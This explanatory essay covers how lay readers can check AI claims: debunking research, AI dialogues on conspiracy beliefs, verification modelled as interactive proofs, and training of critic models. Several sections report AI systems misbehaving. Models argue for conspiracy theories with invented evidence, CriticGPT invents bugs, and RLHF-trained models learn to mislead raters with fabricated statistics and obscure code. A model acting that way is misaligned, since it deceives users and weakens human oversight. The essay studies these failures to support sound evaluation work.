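One way to catch a dishonest publisher is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts this with checklists like the CRAAP test, which has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A dishonest publisher can make a page do well on much of such a checklist by choosing the date, the credentials and the "about us" text, but has less control over what others write.

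*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up that recommended fact-checking techniques to the general public in a social media setting. The techniques included lateral reading and click restraint, which means looking over the search results before opening one. The study found evidence that these techniques make judgments more accurate, especially when people know little about the source. Paying people for accuracy also helped, even when the content came from technical reports that were hard for them to assess. But participants could ignore the pop-up's advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lateral reading itself.

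*Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends simple aids that turn such checks into habits, because formal teaching is slow and unlikely to reach older people. A model could provide an aid like this by suggesting a search, such as an institute's name and the word "funding". If the model links to an article about the institute instead, the reader again relies on the model's choice of source.

### What debunking research supports

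Common advice for writing corrections is to lead with the fact. *Beyond Belief Correction* (2024) compares two formats, including the "truth sandwich", which puts factual information before and after the false claim. With this format, people who read only the first line still come away with the fact.

Another recommendation is to replace the false explanation with the true one. If a post presents an old photograph as last week's flood, readers who are told only that it isn't are left wondering what it shows. If the correction also includes the photograph's date and location, readers have a different explanation to believe and details they can look up.

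A correction can also expose the trick behind a misleading argument. Schmid and Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* reports six experiments comparing two ways to answer someone who denies scientific findings. A topic rebuttal corrects the content, while a technique rebuttal exposes the method of persuasion. Pocket gives the example of someone who argues that vaccines are not completely safe. A topic rebuttal would be that vaccines have an excellent safety record, and a technique rebuttal would be that this person demands an impossible standard, since no medicine is 100% safe.

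When nobody answered the denier, people's attitudes to vaccination and similar behaviour got worse, and either kind of rebuttal helped. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one, or that rebuttals backfired, even among groups such as US conservatives. Betsch told Scientific American that technique rebuttals are particularly effective and economical, presumably because the same techniques appear in many debates.

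Giving lay readers both the technique rebuttal and the topic rebuttal is still useful. They can test the technique rebuttal just by asking themselves whether any medicine is perfectly safe, but it shows only that the argument is bad. They need the topic rebuttal and its sources to learn how safe vaccines are.

The effects of debunking are usually modest. Researchers often report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues cite an average of 0.40 for conventional debunking of health misinformation. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review, found effects of 0.3 to 0.56 in three comparisons where researchers had prepared people to resist persuasion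 tactics. Most other effects of this kind of preparation were small.

### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that corrections often failed because they were too general. Committed believers may know a lot about their theory, and a standard correction doesn't address the specific evidence that convinced them.

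Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received all this and tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

In the first study, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (d = 1.15), and in a larger second study the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). After the conversation in the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

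*Just the facts* tested what made these conversations work, using eight variants with 1,297 people. The conversations still worked when the model answered concisely, when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

Who people think they are talking to may matter too. Ballot and colleagues repeated the experiment with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. When people knew they were talking to an AI system, their belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group (d = 0.63). When they thought they were talking to a person, the difference was 13.8 points, although the model had the same instructions. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy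 beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found no meaningful difference between the AI and human labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have since become warier of AI, particularly about health.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when little evidence was available. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated conversation did (d = 0.38 and 0.37), and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. This suggests that answering people's own reasons helps, though a conversation may also just hold their attention better than a list.

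After the Trump shooting, the model could give few facts, so its replies more often contained questions and advice to be cautious. Participants' trust in the official explanation did not rise significantly, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation yet. Two months later, they were less likely than the control groups to hold conspiracy beliefs about a second attempt on Trump's life. But the corresponding test after the Kirk killing, which measured beliefs about a later attack on a church, found no significant difference.

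### The same method can promote falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models then argued for or against it. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the model argued for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
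|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Some results suggested that the truth had an advantage. The first model in the table moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But average belief moved about as far in either direction. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after GPT-4o corrected its false claims.

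A change in belief therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the claims. These experiments measured how confident people were, and their ratings could be the same whether they verified every claim or none. Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". The 2024 conversations made people's beliefs more accurate because the model's claims were accurate. People might well have believed false claims too, as they did with Danry and colleagues' deceptive explanations.

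Even checking each claim might not have protected them. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet those arguments still raised belief. The model could pick facts that seemed to support the theories and leave out their context.

### A technical verdict rewritten

A model's verdict on the hydroxychloroquine post might read:

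> The cited 2005 study reports that chloroquine inhibited SARS-CoV-1, the virus that causes SARS, in monkey cells grown in a lab. It does not establish that hydroxychloroquine, a related drug, works in people against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

This is accurate, but few lay readers could do anything with it. "This is false, because the study wasn't done on people" would be much easier to read, but it doesn't tell them how to check. A better version would be:

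> The study linked in this post does not show that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Researchers tested a related drug, chloroquine, on cells in a laboratory, using the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The post treats their result as if it came from COVID-19 patients. You can check this by looking at the study's date and searching its text for "Vero E6". You should find that it dates from 2005, more than ten years before COVID-19 appeared, and that Vero E6 is the name of the cells the researchers infected. If you don't, you can disregard this explanation. This check does not tell you whether hydroxychloroquine helps patients. That takes trials in patients, which are hard to judge without training, so you can look up what your national health agency says about them.

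The new version starts with the finding, says what the study did test and points out the trick in the post. The date is the easiest part to check, because readers don't need any biology to see that a study from 2005 can't have tested a drug against COVID-19.

The rewrite keeps one technical term, "Vero E6 cells", because readers of the verdict need the exact name to search for it, even though they don't need to know what the cells are. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found machine-simplified summaries easier to understand than the originals in 73 of 92 judgments, but replacing technical terms with general phrases made the text less precise. Telling readers of the verdict what they should find also gives them a chance to catch a mistake by the model. The simplified explanations of fake images in LayLens didn't give readers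 that chance.

The last paragraph of the rewrite moves from what is true to whom to believe. Without it, readers who had just confirmed the date and the cells might think they had also confirmed that the drug doesn't work. Some may think so anyway, since in experiments on the easiness effect, warnings only partly reduced readers' overconfidence.

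## Deciding how many checks are enough

A reader who confirms that the study in the hydroxychloroquine post dates from 2005 and contains the term "Vero E6" has made two checks, and both came out as the model predicted. Whether two are enough depends on how often a wrong explanation would pass such checks and how often readers misread what they find. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a calculation by treating a person's review of a language model's claim as an interactive proof, with the model as prover and the person as verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) assumed an ideal verifier, but the newer work allows for people who make mistakes.

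### The protocol

The main example is a conference schedule that a language model has drawn up and described as free of conflicts. Every session has to fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and overlapping sessions can't share a speaker or a room. Ten sessions have 100 requirements, one on availability for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions.

The organiser writes this list before questioning the model, and the schedule and records then stay fixed. If the model changes the schedule, a new review begins. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records. Suppose the requirement drawn is that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. The model has to point to both entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If Lee's panel starts at 10:15 but the keynote doesn't end until 10:30,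 the check fails and the organiser rejects the claim at once.

If the check passes, the organiser adds to a running total of evidence and accepts the claim when the total reaches a threshold set in advance. The number of rounds is also limited, because people have limited attention. If the organiser reaches that limit before the total reaches the threshold, they reject the claim. A rejection means only that the evidence fell short, not that the schedule has a conflict.

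The evidence starts at 1. How much a passed check adds depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim could pass the check if the organiser carried it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the organiser does carry it out correctly. The probability that a false claim passes in practice is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a δ of 5%, the threshold is 20.

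The organiser can also ask questions that only clarify, such as what a session is about. The answer may help them choose what to check next, but a faulty schedule would pass as easily as a sound one. In the formula, q and q̄ are both 1, so the evidence stays the same, although the question uses up a round. Likewise, someone who asks a model ten follow-up questions about a suspicious email and gets ten sensible answers may understand the verdict better without having more reason to accept it.

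### The two guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove one guarantee for false claims and one for true claims.

- Soundness: if the claim is false, the probability that the organiser ever accepts it is at most δ, whatever the model answers.
- Completeness: if the claim is true and the model is honest, the organiser accepts it with probability at least (a₁c₁)(a₂c₂)…(a_K c_K). Here a is the lowest probability that the model gives an adequate answer in a given round, and K is the number of rounds it takes to reach the threshold when nothing goes wrong.

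The soundness guarantee assumes that q and c hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. The model needn't be honest, and the rounds needn't be independent. When the claim is false, each check either multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or reduces it to zero, so the evidence can't grow on average. The organiser is like a gambler who starts with one coin and never gets better than fair odds, and whose chance of ever holding 20 coins is at most one in 20.

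The completeness guarantee requires K to fit within the limit on rounds. It also requires that a true claim always passes when the model answers adequately and the organiser makes no mistake. Since every factor in the product is at most 1, an extra check can lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim but never raise it.

### A worked example with independent checks

If checks are independent and a false claim passes each one at most half the time, it passes all of five checks with probability at most 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. Freivalds' check, a 1977 method for testing a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), meets these conditions if the random column used in each check is drawn independently. To test whether AB = C, the verifier draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time.

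If the reader also overlooks one failed check in ten, a false claim passes each check with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five checks now leave a 5.03% chance of accepting it, so the reader needs six to get below 5%. Suppose also that a true claim passes each check 98% of the time and fails the other 2% because of bad answers and misreadings. The table shows the results, in per cent, as the number of checks grows.

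| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.6 | 94.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 90.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 85.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 81.7 |

A reader who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 15% of true ones can make six, seven or eight checks. If the reader wants to reject at most 10% of true claims, no number of checks works, because five let through slightly too many false claims and six reject 11.4% of true ones. A longer conversation can't solve this, so the reader needs checks that false claims are less likely to pass or that people can carry out more easily.

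The 98% is also optimistic, because it assumes that readers who overlook a tenth of failures almost never see a failure where there is none. Zhang and colleagues use a single number, c, for both kinds of mistake, so with c = 0.9 their theorem would guarantee only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that the reader accepts a true claim.

### One conflict among a hundred requirements

Random checks of the schedule are much weaker than Freivalds' check. With one conflict among J requirements, a random draw misses it with probability q = 1 − 1/J. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold. If the organiser draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and follows up suspicious answers in the rest, the number rises to 1,663, because nobody can say how often a follow-up would expose a conflict. Checking all 100 requirements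 once would be far quicker.

Random checks are more useful against widespread faults. Suppose a legal brief cites 60 cases, some of which may be invented. If at least a fifth were invented, each random draw would have at least a 20% chance of finding one, and 14 draws would all miss them at most 4.4% of the time. A reader who draws 14 cases and finds them all genuine can therefore conclude with some confidence that fewer than a fifth are invented, but not that all 60 are genuine.

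If the model instead claims that Lee's sessions overlap, the organiser can check this with one comparison. A false claim can't pass a correct comparison, so q = 0 and the only remaining risk is the organiser's 10% chance of making a mistake. It therefore makes sense to ask a colleague to check too, which would reduce the risk to 1% if their mistakes were independent.

### Several small checks or one large one

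A single check of the whole claim can be exact and still fail because it is too hard for the person doing it. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of testing a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices, using the same tools and total effort. Multiplying the matrices directly would settle the claim, but they assume the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product could then be as high as 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' check reduce this to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time.

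They model the reliability of a check as

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r),

where ℓ is the load, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind. The factor f rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise. Splitting a review spreads the same effort over more checks and gives a true claim more chances to fail. Small checks are therefore better only if each has a much lower load than the large one. Experts can cope with a heavier load, so they may gain nothing from splitting the review, while lay readers presumably gain the most.

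The matrix example shows that small checks can outperform direct multiplication, but not how often they do, because the loads are assumed. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed load of direct multiplication, its risk of false acceptance falls to 3.4%, so it also meets the 5% target, and it accepts 96.6% of correct products.

### Fatigue and rare errors

The assumption that readers overlook one failed check in ten may be optimistic, because a reader who uses a good model will seldom see a check fail. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on visual search tasks, such as baggage screening. When targets become rare, the share people miss can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%. If readers overlooked 40% of failed checks, the worked example would need nine checks instead of six, and readers would accept only 83% of true claims.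 Comparing two times on a schedule is easier than finding a knife in an X-ray image, so readers could overlook less than 40%.

How reliably people check also depends on what has just happened. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes were silent, meaning the program still passed the automatic tests. Participants found and fixed these in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

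Participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so its exact size means little. But Zhang and colleagues' theorems require a value of c that holds after every possible history, and an average of 39% would hide such a drop.

Spreading checks out can still save work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise AI agents on multi-step tasks. When the agents paused for confirmation at chosen points instead of only at the end, people finished 13.5% sooner, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Much of the saving probably came from catching errors before the agent built on them, which isn't possible with a finished email or photograph.

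In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks when another minute of checking stops being worth the time, rather than setting an acceptable error rate. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft and ten to repair it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, for less than a minute if 1% do, and not at all below 0.85%.

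To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 of its drafts and find no errors. The number of checks is roughly three divided by the error rate, as it is for random draws from the schedule. Someone who asks a model about one suspicious email a month would need 29 years to collect that many drafts. Lijo tested parts of this model on AI reviewers, not on people.

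### Judges who each saw one step

Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't by itself make the steps reliable. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this in an experiment on factored evaluation, in which different people judge different steps of an argument and a fixed rule combines their judgments.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The rule accepted the main claim only if the judges rated every step likely enough.

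The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining the judgments, factored evaluation accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings did much worse. With one of them, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims.

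Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most steps as more likely true than not, even in arguments for false claims. They were particularly bad at noticing missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The argument for it was that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both points sound relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't expose the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and quoting a review can't show what it leaves out.

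Nobody knew Zhang and colleagues' q for these steps, and the experts had chosen the steps to support their own claims. A schedule with a conflict must break at least one requirement on the organiser's list, but a false claim about a film can rest on steps that all look sound.

### Where the bounds come from

Zhang and colleagues' theorems take q, c and a as given. For the schedule, q comes from drawing at random from a complete list of requirements. For the matrices, it comes from algebra, and for a formal mathematical proof, it can come from a program that checks every line.

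Most suspicious artifacts have no such structure. Nobody can write a list of requirements for emails such that every scam breaks at least one. A reader can check whether the sender's domain is the official one, but a criminal using a stolen account will always pass that check, so q is 1 and the pass contributes nothing to the formula. The check is still worth making, because many scams fail it. How many fail depends on what criminals are currently doing, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds against anything they might do. Claims about how a program behaves on every possible input raise a similar problem, and Zhang and colleagues exclude them.

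Some artifacts have parts that a reader can list and sample, such as the citations in a brief or the averages in a psychology paper. The results of checking the sample apply only to the listed items, and a brief can still misdescribe its cases even if they all exist.

The model may also influence the checks. In the schedule example, the organiser writes the list and makes the draws, so the model can't steer the review away from a conflict. In an ordinary conversation, the model chooses which details to reveal and can offer only those that will pass. Zhang and colleagues also note that a model could present accurate answers in a way that makes the check harder to carry out. The value of c would have to hold even then, and they point out that an average success rate from an experiment can't establish that.

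The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If a model revises a rejected answer and resubmits it, the overall chance of a false acceptance rises with each review. Five independent reviews of false claims, each with a 5% chance of false acceptance, would lead to at least one false acceptance 23% of the time.

Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. In *Trust but Verify*, Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model acts as the verifier, most of them from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026). The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, and the verifier accepts it, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The verifier has no prescribed checks or evidence threshold, and can accept an answer without challenging anything. Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees don't carry over to this setting.

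The results varied with question difficulty. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the verifier accepted 67% of the prover's correct first answers without any change and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, it succeeded 6% of the time, or 9% when they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 25% of correct first answers and 32% of wrong ones. This may be because it lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A lay reader who can choose which claims to question could easily do the same.

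## Training a model to write critiques that help the reader judge

A model can help lay readers choose what to question by writing a critique, which states what is wrong with an artifact and where. When developers train a model to write critiques, what it learns depends on the examples they collect and what they reward.

### The training data

Developers first need artifacts with known flaws. They can collect naturally occurring ones, such as phishing emails that recipients have reported, but the flaws in these tend to be easier to spot, since somebody has already noticed them.

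Planting flaws gives harder examples. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The programmers also described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.

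The descriptions of the planted bugs are expert labels of where each flaw is. Without them, raters struggle to tell a critique that identifies the real problem from one that makes an obscure complaint. Raters who had the description agreed with each other more often, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

Artifacts with planted flaws can differ from those with natural flaws in ways unrelated to the flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did this poorly, but larger ones did better, so a large critic might learn to recognise the editing instead of the bug. As a precaution, the people who plant the flaws could also make harmless edits to the sound artifacts.

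The training set needs sound artifacts as well as flawed ones, because a model trained only on flawed ones could score perfectly by calling everything fraudulent. In an inbox where one email in a hundred is phishing, 99 of every 100 accusations by that model would be false.

The sound artifacts should include some that look suspicious, such as a genuine security alert with an urgent tone. Otherwise the model may learn to flag anything that resembles a flawed example, as Singh and colleagues' fallacy detector did. The model must also be allowed to answer that it found nothing wrong. Sound artifacts are harder to label because someone has to be confident that they contain no flaws. McAleese and colleagues included some unmodified code, and raters agreed less about critiques of it.

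### Critiques of misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

The researchers then asked people to list the flaws in new summaries, either without help or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

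People with the model's help also reported more flaws in general. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of these reports valid, compared with 73% of the reports from people working alone. Because there were more reports, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that summaries have no objective standard, so a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one.

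The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. A developer could use a separate score, an estimate of whether the summary had any flaw, to decide whether to ask for a critique.

This score contained information that the critiques lacked. The researchers generated pairs of summaries and chose the better one in two ways, by the model's flaw score and by how serious people considered the flaws in its critiques. Choosing by the flaw score gave better summaries, and the gap remained with larger models. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension questions, the critiques did better. The researchers suggest that a model may recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes. That could be a sound basis for a verdict, but a reader can't confirm it by looking at the summary.

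### CriticGPT and the bugs it invented

McAleese and colleagues used their planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. They had contractors rate several critiques of the same code, trained a reward model to predict those ratings, and then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques with higher predicted ratings.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to those of paid reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught far more planted bugs than the reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

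It also invented bugs much more often than they did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a long one scores 1.4 and criticises five. With k = 0.1, the short critique wins 2.2 to 1.9, but with k = 0.3, the long one wins 2.9 to 2.6. Raising k therefore favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones.

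McAleese and colleagues don't know the best balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Lay readers can't remove invented bugs, so a critic that writes for them should probably use a lower k, even though it would miss more real bugs.

### Agreement with expert critiques

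CriticGPT's reward came from people's ratings. A developer could instead reward a model for making the same points as an expert. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that compares two answers, writes a critique and says which answer is better. They point out that if the reward depends only on the final choice, a model can earn it by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the guess. The same problem arises if a model is rewarded only for a correct verdict of "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy".

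EnGRICH uses a second model, trained on human critiques, to list the key points that a good critique should make. It then counts how many of these points the critique makes correctly (m), leaves out (u) or misstates (e). The critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that makes three of five points correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The model earns 1 + λq for a correct choice, where λ sets how much the critique counts, and nothing for a wrong choice, however good the critique. (Badly formatted output earns −1.)

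Models trained this way chose better on seven benchmarks than models rewarded for the choice alone. The benchmarks don't measure whether the critiques helped anyone. The formula counts only the points on the list, so a critique that includes all of them plus five invented flaws still scores 1. For a sound artifact, a list of flaws would be empty and the formula would give 0/0, so a developer would need a separate rule that penalises every accusation. Laypeople may also be unable to check an expert's points.

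### Human approval

Rater approval is easier to collect, and developers can train on it using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT. The reward measures how good an output looks to a rater in the time available, so a model can increase its reward by making wrong outputs look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using either of two reward models. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the quick tests that people tend to write. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each answer, with access to the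 story.

The table shows how much more often people approved of the outputs after training, in percentage points, and how often they accepted wrong ones, in per cent.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
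| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tried.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found that the training had cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the trained model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not tell whether an answer was right.

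They reran the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near chance in the original training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead.

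In a response published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2026), members of the original team defended the setup. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long sources.

The critics seem right that the figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But the original setup resembles the position of a lay rater who sees an argument for a verdict and cannot check it. Such a rater's approval mostly measures how persuasive the argument is.

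### The change in a reader's accuracy

A reward can instead measure whether a critique moves readers towards the truth. Let y be 1 if the artifact is untrustworthy and 0 if it is sound. A reader estimates the probability that it is untrustworthy, first without the critique (b) and then with it (b′). The reward is the reduction in squared error:

R = (b − y)² − (b′ − y)².

Suppose a critique calls the genuine login alert from Notion fraudulent because the address mail.notion.so "imitates" the company's name and the message demands quick action. A reader who thought the alert was 30% likely to be fraudulent now thinks it is 90% likely, and rates this clear, confident critique 6 out of 7. A reward based on approval would be high, but R = 0.3² − 0.9² = −0.72. The table compares this case with two others, using invented numbers for all three.

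| Email and critique | Suspicion before | Suspicion after | Approval (1–7) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine alert, persuasive accusation | 30% | 90% | 6 | −0.72 |
| Genuine alert, explanation that notion.so belongs to Notion | 30% | 5% | 5 | +0.09 |
| Phishing email, persuasive accusation | 30% | 90% | 6 | +0.48 |

Training on approval would favour the accusation over the explanation, whereas training on R would favour the explanation, but only if the data includes enough sound emails. If a share s of the emails is sound, a model that always accuses gets an average reward of 0.48(1 − s) − 0.72s, which is positive until s reaches 40%. A model trained with R on phishing emails alone would therefore still learn to accuse every time.

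R can also reward persuasion. If a model's verdicts are usually right, it can raise readers' accuracy by getting them to believe whatever it says, so a bare "this is fraudulent" may score as high as evidence they can check. To distinguish persuasion from checkable evidence, a developer has to include persuasive critiques that are wrong, for example from a model trained to deceive.

The reward is also hard to obtain. Someone has to know the truth about every artifact, and each critique of the same email needs a new reader, because someone who has already judged the email can't judge it afresh. Wen and colleagues measured how often readers were wrong but did not train models on that measure. They trained models directly on whether the output was correct, and these models misled people far less often when their output was wrong.

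### A weaker model's success after reading

A cheaper option is to replace the reader with a weaker model. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained "teacher" models this way on mathematics and programming problems. The teacher receives a problem q together with its solution s, and writes an explanation t. The student then reads the problem and the explanation, and the first part of the reward is

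r_SS = average of log π(s | t, q) + α × minimum of log π(s | t, q).

π is the probability that the student assigns to each piece of the solution, and α sets how much the least probable piece counts. The reward rises as these probabilities rise.

A teacher could exploit this by copying the solution into the explanation. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty, λr_KL, for wording that the teacher rates as likely because it has the solution, but that the student rates as unlikely given the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty pushes the teacher towards steps that the student could follow.

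The explanations worked well as training data for other models. A small student model trained on them averaged 49.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for a similar model trained on edited reasoning from much larger models.

It is less clear that the method would produce good critiques. A teacher that knows the verdict could just state it, and the penalty might be small because "this email is fraudulent" is an ordinary sentence. The penalty could also discourage the best evidence, which is often a fact the student could not have guessed, such as ICANN's statement that it never writes from icann-support.org.

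A student model may also find things helpful that people don't. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, written justifications greatly improved the accuracy of model judges but not that of undergraduates.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

X, the social media platform, lets volunteers attach short notes with sources to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate these Community Notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

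r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

The term μ represents how generous raters are in general, and i_u represents how generous this rater is. The product f_u · f_n represents how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

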